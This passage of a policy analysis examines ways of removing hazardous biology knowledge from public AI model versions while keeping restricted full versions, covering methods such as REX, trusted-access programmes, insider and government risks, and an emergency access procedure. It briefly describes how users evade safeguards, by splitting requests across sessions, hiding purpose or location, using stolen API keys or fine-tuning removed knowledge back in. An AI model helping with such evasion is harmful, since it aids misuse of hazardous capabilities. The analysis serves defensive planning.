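At the strictest setting, the full version, even with the reserved units in place, performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing. Looser settings improved its performance a lot and still allowed effective removal.

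GRAM has a comparable setting, the share of hazardous batches that can adjust the core. In the test on children's stories, raising that share from none to all increased the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics that were switched on, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics that were switched off. Improving the full version can therefore leave the public version less thoroughly cleaned, so a developer has to test both before choosing the setting.

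### Moving knowledge inside a finished model

A developer has to choose GRAM or SGTM before pretraining begins, but REX works on a model that already exists. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented REX in October in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. It requires a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Two of the three models in the study had 256 experts per layer and used eight for each token, plus one that is always on.

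The method has four steps:

1. The developer measures which experts the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. It copies the top eight in each layer and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the model further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the copied experts, general text has to do without them, and the router learns to send hazardous text to them.
3. It removes the copied experts and uses light unlearning to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains elsewhere.
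4. It puts the copied experts back and fine-tunes the whole model to follow instructions. This is the full version. Removing the copied experts again gives the public version.

The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. Guessing would score 25%.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
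| Original model | 84.0% | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| REX, full version | 81.7% | 78.6% | 76.4% |
| REX, public version | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| REX, experts removed before fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Unlearning alone (RMU) | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

The full versions kept most of the original score, and the public versions scored far lower than models that had only gone through unlearning. Jin and colleagues also applied REX to cybersecurity, where the public versions scored between 27% and 34%.

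The fourth row is more relevant to an open-weight release. In step 4, the copied experts absorb hazardous knowledge that returns during fine-tuning, and the developer then removes those experts. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have them, so any knowledge that returns during fine-tuning stays in the model. When the researchers fine-tuned models without the copied experts, scores rose to between 56% and 65%, even though the fine-tuning instructions left out life-science material, which an attacker would include.

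REX also relies heavily on unlearning. Removing the copied experts without the cleanup in step 3 left the three models scoring 63% to 70%. Much of the hazardous knowledge in the public version is therefore suppressed rather than removed, which is probably why so much of it returns.

The public versions also lost useful knowledge. On biology and health exam subjects, the three public versions scored 12 to 15 points below the original models. Vaccine researchers without access to the full version would be among the most affected.

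### Choosing for a team that needs access within a week

Suppose a developer offers one public model on its own servers, and a virology team at a health agency needs the restricted capability within seven days. In the next table, the decision takes one day and giving the team access takes another. The training and testing times come from the earlier example of a prepared developer. All the figures are invented.

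| Form of reserve | Work left after preparation | Total time | Ready within a week? | If the developer prepared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled data | Collect, train and test (11 days) | 13 days | No | Months |
| Unfiltered checkpoint | Load it on isolated servers (1 day) | 3 days | Yes | A new pretraining run |
| Separate branch | Load it on isolated servers (1 day) | 3 days | Yes | Months |
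| Detachable part | Attach it on isolated servers (1 day) | 3 days | Yes | A new pretraining run, or REX if the model has the knowledge |
| Permission limit | None | 2 days | Yes | 2 days, if the model has the knowledge |

The three reserves that take three days qualify only if the developer has finished and tested them. A checkpoint saved right after pretraining can continue text but may not follow instructions reliably, so the developer would still have to fine-tune it.

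If the developer has prepared nothing, its options depend on whether the public model contains virology knowledge. If it does, and a classifier blocks access to that knowledge, the developer can lift the block for the team. If the developer filtered virology out of the training data, it can't restore the capability in time. REX won't help, because it can only move knowledge that the model already has. The team would have to put relevant papers in its prompts or use other tools.

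A developer that is planning ahead can choose among four forms. A permission limit is the easiest, and Token Inoculation might make its refusals more precise, but the public servers would hold the whole capability. If the developer thinks theft from those servers is a serious risk, a branch is the simplest alternative. If only one domain is hazardous, GRAM's ability to combine modules has no benefit, and its small lead over the adapter on virology may disappear in a fairer comparison. GRAM becomes more attractive if the developer can't label its training data well, or if a trial shows that the branch reasons less well about virology than a model that learned virology in pretraining.

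A permission limit isn't an option for an open-weight model, so the developer would need to train a public version on filtered data and keep a separate branch private. If the model is already finished, the developer could use REX, but it should expect users to recover some of the hazardous knowledge.

None of the three detachable methods has been shown to work on a model as large as the leading commercial ones. GRAM's largest test used a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens. Training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 12,000 times as much computing. REX has worked on a model with 35 billion parameters, but its evidence about biology comes from multiple-choice tests. Nobody has shown that a GRAM model keeps its knowledge separate after it is fine-tuned to follow instructions. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

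The health agency also needs to know whether the full version is useful, which a compute ratio alone can't show. A developer could build a GRAM model, a branch and an ordinary unfiltered model of the same size, give all three the usual fine-tuning, and have virologists compare them on laboratory problems. A separate group could try to recover the removed capability by training the public versions on hundreds of millions of tokens of biology papers. Without these results, a developer that has promised the agency's team access within a week should also keep an ordinary unfiltered model, because it is the only full version whose usefulness doesn't depend on an experimental method.

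## Deciding who may use the full version, and when

A developer that can open a full version to a health agency within a week can open it to someone else just as fast. This is an objection to removing a capability while keeping a full version in reserve, or the means to rebuild one quickly. Developers remove a capability so that safety no longer depends on a gatekeeper. But with either kind of reserve, some of the developer's staff can bring the capability back, and other people can persuade, order, bribe or rob them. After the work of removal, use of the capability again depends only on permission.

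Defenders of a reserve can reply that the public version still lacks the capability and that far fewer people can undo the limit. The first claim is largely true if the developer filtered the training data. A user who invents a research project or words a request to get past a classifier gains little, because that version was never trained on the virology.

Having fewer gatekeepers doesn't always make the capability safer, though. Suppose that a million people a year try to trick a model behind a permission limit, and each has a one in ten million chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. Now suppose that 20 employees control a separate full version, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of giving in to a bribe, a threat or a good lie. The chance that at least one gives in is about 2%. But attackers who know that only 20 people matter will concentrate on them. If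 that raises each employee's chance of giving in to 1%, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, which is higher than the 10% for the permission limit.

If any two of the 20 have to act together, the 18% falls to 1.7%, assuming they fail independently. Their failures wouldn't be independent under a government order, which reaches all 20 at once, and a thief who copies the file doesn't need anyone's approval. These figures are invented, but they show that a reserve needs much better protection than an ordinary customer account.

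| Who wants the capability | Public model that has it, behind a limit | Public version without it, full version kept apart | Removed, with nothing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who lies or gets round a filter | May succeed | Gets only what the filter missed or the user supplies | Same |
| A thief who copies the public servers | Gets everything | Has to retrain the model | Has to retrain the model |
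| A thief who reaches the reserve | There is no separate reserve | Gets everything | Finds nothing |
| A corrupt employee | Can lift the limit, unless a colleague must agree | Can open the reserve, unless a colleague must agree | Needs a training project |
| An approved user with bad intentions | Can misuse whatever the approval opened | Same | There are no approved users |
| A government with power over the developer | Gets access almost at once | Gets access within days | Has to order a restoration and wait |

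Removal with a reserve therefore protects against members of the public and thieves who reach only the public servers. It does not guarantee protection against a government, a corrupt employee, an approved user or a thief who reaches the full version. This protection is still a large gain for an open-weight model.

Anthropic can't use this reply for its own arrangement, because its public and restricted versions are the same model. This is still true of the versions it released in November 2026, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has a separate family of models for biology, but it also offers its ordinary models to vetted organisations for biological work, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Those ordinary models evidently have some abilities that OpenAI doesn't want to give everyone.

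Companies do face pressure to lift limits on their models. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic refused to give in, but another company might not, and a government that wanted a model without limits on virology could apply the same pressure to anyone who kept a full version.

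### What the access programmes check

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-science research, in April 2026. At first only businesses in the United States could use it, but in September the company opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

The conditions in OpenAI's *Request access* apply mostly to organisations. An applicant must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse by its own staff, and name someone accountable for safety. The organisation may give access only to people who need it and must withdraw it promptly when they no longer do. The person who submits the form must show government identification.

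OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. Research is for work at the frontier of biology, and an organisation with Discovery access must pass a further review to get Research access. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, perhaps because it examines Research applicants more thoroughly before admitting them.

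A related programme, Rosalind Biodefense, gives free access to teams that build defences, such as systems for early detection or screening DNA orders. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* reports that the company also extended access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which is working on vaccines against epidemic threats, including the Ebola outbreak. According to the *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and doesn't give detailed feedback on those it turns down.

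Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The program loosens Mythos's biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the other safeguards in place. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' conversations for 30 days to check them for misuse.

The newest arrangement is Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which Reid (2026) reported on in October in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. According to the government's description, republished in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will be an independent non-profit that works on early detection, vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it trusted access to their models, and Google DeepMind will "look to provide" such access. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that DeepMind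 already lets trusted researchers use its latest models to design vaccines.

| Programme | Who can get in | How many and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists, at first only in US organisations | "First participants" by August, with applications open by November |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | A "limited set" has the newest Research model |
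| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide with a defensive project | Continuous review, with no stated deadline |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | The lab and its partners | Announced in October, so it has no record yet |

None of the descriptions of these programmes includes the total number of organisations admitted or the usual wait for a decision. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic reported extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

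Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with almost all biology blocked, and in September it still said only that it expected to open enrolment "soon". Scientists who wanted the strongest Claude model for virology therefore waited at least 12 weeks, unless they were among the first participants. A vaccine team with three weeks to choose a design could have missed its deadline.

Little of this delay is technical. Once an organisation has GPT-Rosalind, its administrator can change a user's permissions, and the change takes effect within about five minutes. In business accounts, however, the newest Research model is off during a two-week preview unless an administrator turns it on. An organisation preparing for an emergency should decide whether to turn it on, and complete any forms, before it needs the model.

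### Why purpose is hard to check

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biology cases. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that users in all five cases got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research.

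Anthropic could read what these users had asked Claude, but it still wasn't sure what they intended. Partly for that reason, it withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A reviewer with only an application form would know less. The chikungunya proposal could have come from a real scientist with a valid passport and a grant deadline, and checking those details would not have shown whether the work was meant for a vaccine or a weapon.

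Anthropic reasonably treated concealment as a warning sign, but hiding an experiment's purpose is a much better reason for suspicion than hiding a location. Scientists in a blocked region can't use Claude without hiding where they are, whatever they plan to do.

People can also hide a purpose by dividing the work. In the same report, Anthropic describes weapons developers who spread their requests over many sessions so that no single one revealed the aim. In another case, a buyer for Russian defence customers asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which each looked ordinary alone. A programme that judges one question at a time would miss both. Keeping conversations for 30 days helps, but a patient user could spread a project over a year.

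Attackers may be able to steal access instead of applying for it. Criminals who had broken into several companies spent about three weeks using one stolen API key, a code that lets a program use an AI model and bills the key's owner. If the key had belonged to an approved virology laboratory, the criminals would have had the laboratory's permissions too.

We can learn little from this evidence about how well trusted access works. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and all five biology cases involved its weaker models. The only case involving Fable or Mythos models was illicit distillation, in which someone tries to extract a model's abilities by collecting its answers. People outside Anthropic also can't tell how many honest researchers lost their accounts because their work looked similar to these cases.

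A programme can reliably check who applicants are, where they work and whether their employer takes responsibility for them, but not what they intend. Approval should therefore give them access only to what their stated project needs, and someone should check that their later questions fit that project. If a laboratory approved to study antibodies against influenza began asking how to obtain a different virus, it would have to explain why.

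### Scientists who can't get in

These conditions suit large companies and rich universities. A small laboratory may do excellent work but have no formal programme against misuse by insiders, or nobody with time to run one. Some limits are also geographic. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, although Anthropic was working with the government to admit foreign partners. GPT-Rosalind is open worldwide, but its special plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities.

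In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. Biologists and chemists could apply, but they could use only the weaker Opus models.

Excluding researchers does the most damage where outbreaks begin. Researchers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have patients, samples and local knowledge that a laboratory in Boston lacks. CEPI's access to GPT-Rosalind may help them indirectly. But OpenAI's rules allow only internal use by authorised staff, so an approved organisation can't lend its access to a Congolese partner. The partner has to send its question abroad and wait for an answer, or apply separately in the middle of an epidemic.

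Yassif, who works on biosecurity at the non-profit NTI, supports limiting the most powerful biological models to responsible researchers. An unknown laboratory still needs a way to show that it is responsible. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would match restrictions to the risk of each tool, so most scientists would need no special approval for the safer ones. It also recommends that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who host their models under suitable controls.

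A regional health agency could help laboratories pass the checks for access to the full version by vouching for those it already inspects and giving them a secure room to work in. The laboratories would then not have to build their own security departments. However, an attacker could deceive or bribe the agency, so it should be able to vouch only for named people and projects.

### The power that comes with the only copy

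A developer that removes a capability from the public version of a model but keeps it for itself has something valuable. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to bind to 12 biological targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Nearly half the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Anthropic and the US government decide together who can use the model, and access could give some drug companies an advantage over others.

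Anthropic could also become a competitor to drug companies. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that it has built a laboratory for physical experiments and plans to start drug programmes in areas unattractive to drug companies. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, a company that runs drug programmes has a reason to give its partners access before its rivals, and it may hold records of what both have asked the model.

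A customer that distrusts one developer can go to another, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind also give vetted scientists access to strong models. That limits each company's power while their models are about equally good. Judging by Anthropic's figures, the restricted model's lead can also be small. On a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while the less powerful Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. But all three companies could reject the same laboratory for the same reason, and an applicant that gets no explanation can't tell whether it was rejected for safety or commercial reasons.

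Someone other than the developer's sales staff should hear appeals from rejected applicants, and the developer should publish how many applicants it accepts and rejects, by country and type of organisation. If Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab heard the appeals, it would be judging companies it depends on, because up to £200 million of its initial £300 million will come from OpenAI and Anthropic as computing, model credits and support.

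Removing the capability from every version would end the developer's advantage, because the developer would give up the capability too. This is an argument for removal even if thieves and terrorists are not a concern.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide on June 9. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers used it to get information on carrying out a cyberattack, and that this led the US government to intervene.

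The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

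Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains why it is hard to apply an order about nationality only to the people it covers. Many requests come from software companies have built around a model, or from AI agents working on someone's behalf. The developer may know which company is paying but not which employee made the request or what that employee's nationality is.

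Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but had received only verbal evidence. By its account, the method amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have mainly the company's side of the argument.

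On June 26, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls them government organisations, while Anthropic describes them more broadly as a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the method the Amazon researchers had found. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own platforms on July 1 and on the big cloud companies' platforms soon afterwards. It passed more cybersecurity questions to a weaker model than before, and some users complained that it also blocked basic biology.

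The public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days, during an Ebola outbreak that WHO had declared a public health emergency of international concern on May 17. The suspension probably did little harm to the Ebola response, because Fable 5 already sent biology questions to a weaker model, few organisations had Mythos 5, and the response needed vaccine doses more than vaccine designs. But a vaccine team that relied on Mythos 5 and had three weeks to choose a design would have lost 14 of its 21 days if it was among the first users readmitted, and up to 19 if it wasn't.

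Keeping a full version therefore doesn't ensure that anyone can use it in an emergency. The government was worried about one skill that had nothing to do with vaccines, but its order cut off every use of both models. If Anthropic had kept biology and cybersecurity in separate versions, for example by using detachable modules, it could have offered to withdraw only one. It might also have restored access sooner if it had already known the nationality of every Mythos user.

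The AI Biosecurity Lab has particular reason to worry about this, because most of its staff will presumably be foreign nationals under US law. A second order with the same wording would cut them off from the American models the lab depends on.

A health agency can prepare by arranging access to models from at least two developers and testing a weaker model as a fallback. The June order didn't affect OpenAI's models or Anthropic's older ones. Governments could also agree in advance to exempt named emergency teams, including their foreign members, from future orders, unless the concern is about those teams.

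### An emergency procedure

Ordinary vetting is too slow for an outbreak, but giving the full version to whoever asks first would be reckless. The procedure in the table is a proposal, although companies and governments already use parts of it. The delays are invented planning targets, and they apply only if the health agency has already passed the ordinary checks.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Delay it adds | What has been tried |
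|---|---|---|---|
| Named trigger | Someone calls a commercial need an emergency | None, once the trigger has occurred | Health agencies already declare emergencies; using a declaration to open an AI model is a proposal |
| Two or more independent approvers | One corrupt, frightened or mistaken person opens the model | Up to 12 hours | OpenAI requires a separate final approval within the applicant's organisation; independent emergency approvers are a proposal |
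| Narrowest adequate capability | The team gets hazardous help that it doesn't need | 4 hours | OpenAI and Anthropic both offer partial access |
| Logging | Nobody can reconstruct misuse | A few minutes | Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default |
| Expiry date | Emergency access becomes permanent | None at first, then an hour for each renewal | OpenAI tells organisations to withdraw access promptly; automatic expiry is a proposal |
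| Later review | The same wrong approval or refusal happens again | None during the emergency | Anthropic publishes cases of misuse; an outside review of each emergency decision is a proposal |
| Drills | The procedure fails the first time anyone needs it | None during the emergency | Governments rehearse pandemics; timing the opening of a model is a proposal |

The first three steps take about 16 hours, or 3% of a three-week deadline.

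Someone other than the developer or the team asking for access should decide that an emergency exists. A WHO declaration should be one trigger, but not the only one, since it may come late and the United States has left the organisation. A national declaration could also count, as could a public laboratory confirming a dangerous virus with no licensed vaccine. Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed a similar rule for hazardous data, but theirs would lift the restrictions for everyone.

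A list of triggers will miss emergencies that nobody foresaw. A trigger that required a confirmed virus would also have been no help in the first weeks of the hantavirus outbreak, before anyone had identified the cause. The approvers should therefore be able to act without a listed trigger, but only if a third person agrees.

The two approvers could come from the developer and from a public health agency that isn't making the request. Neither should be able to dismiss the other. This makes bribery and persuasion harder, but it doesn't stop a government that has power over both. An approver in another country could refuse such a government's demand to open the model, as long as the developer has no technical way to open it without that approver. No approver could keep the model open against an order to close it.

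Requiring two people to approve a request also makes delays more likely, because either may be asleep, ill or on a plane. If each has a 10% chance of being out of reach, the request will stall 19% of the time. Giving each a deputy who is equally likely to be out of reach reduces that to about 2%. If nobody answers, the model should stay closed, because otherwise an attacker could get in by keeping the request from the approvers.

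The approvers should allow the least powerful option that can do the job. A public version with the right papers in its prompt may be enough. If it isn't, they could give access to a weaker model with looser safeguards, and to the full version only if that model also falls short. Anthropic's protein-design scores suggest that the weaker model may sometimes be nearly as capable, though one test isn't enough to show that this is true of virology.

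A full version can also have limits. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still refuse to help with weaponisation. The vaccine researcher who asks which mutations evade antibodies could work within such a limit, since answering the question doesn't require advice on obtaining or spreading a live virus.

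The developer should record who asked what, what the model answered and who approved the access. These records would contain the most dangerous answers the model gave, so they need the same protection as the model. Someone independent should also review them. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores business customers' conversations on the customers' own infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. That protects trade secrets, but it would let a dishonest laboratory review its own conversations. For emergency access, someone outside the laboratory should review any conversation that the automatic monitoring flags.

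**Expiry.** Access could end after seven days unless both approvers renew it. With this limit, the thief could have used the stolen API key for at most a week instead of about three, unless someone renewed it. The developer should ask about renewal two days before the deadline so that a vaccine team doesn't lose the model partway through its work.

Within about a month of the emergency, people who took no part in the decision should review whether the full version helped and whether the team used it only for the approved project. They should also review refused requests, because approvers who are held accountable only for visible disasters will learn to refuse too often.

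Drills can test a system before an emergency. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports that officials tested the Biothreats Radar in Exercise Pegasus, a pandemic rehearsal with thousands of participants, and then used it during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. The system brings together information on outbreaks for 14 departments and agencies.

A drill for a full version should start with an unexpected message and end when a scientist gets a useful answer to a harmless test question. Some drills should begin on a Friday evening, as the June suspension did. Others should include a false request from someone posing as a health official, because a team that practises only speed will become easy to fool. The developer should plan around the slowest result, not the average. If the drills regularly take longer than three weeks, the developer is risking theft to keep a model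 that would reach the vaccine team too late.
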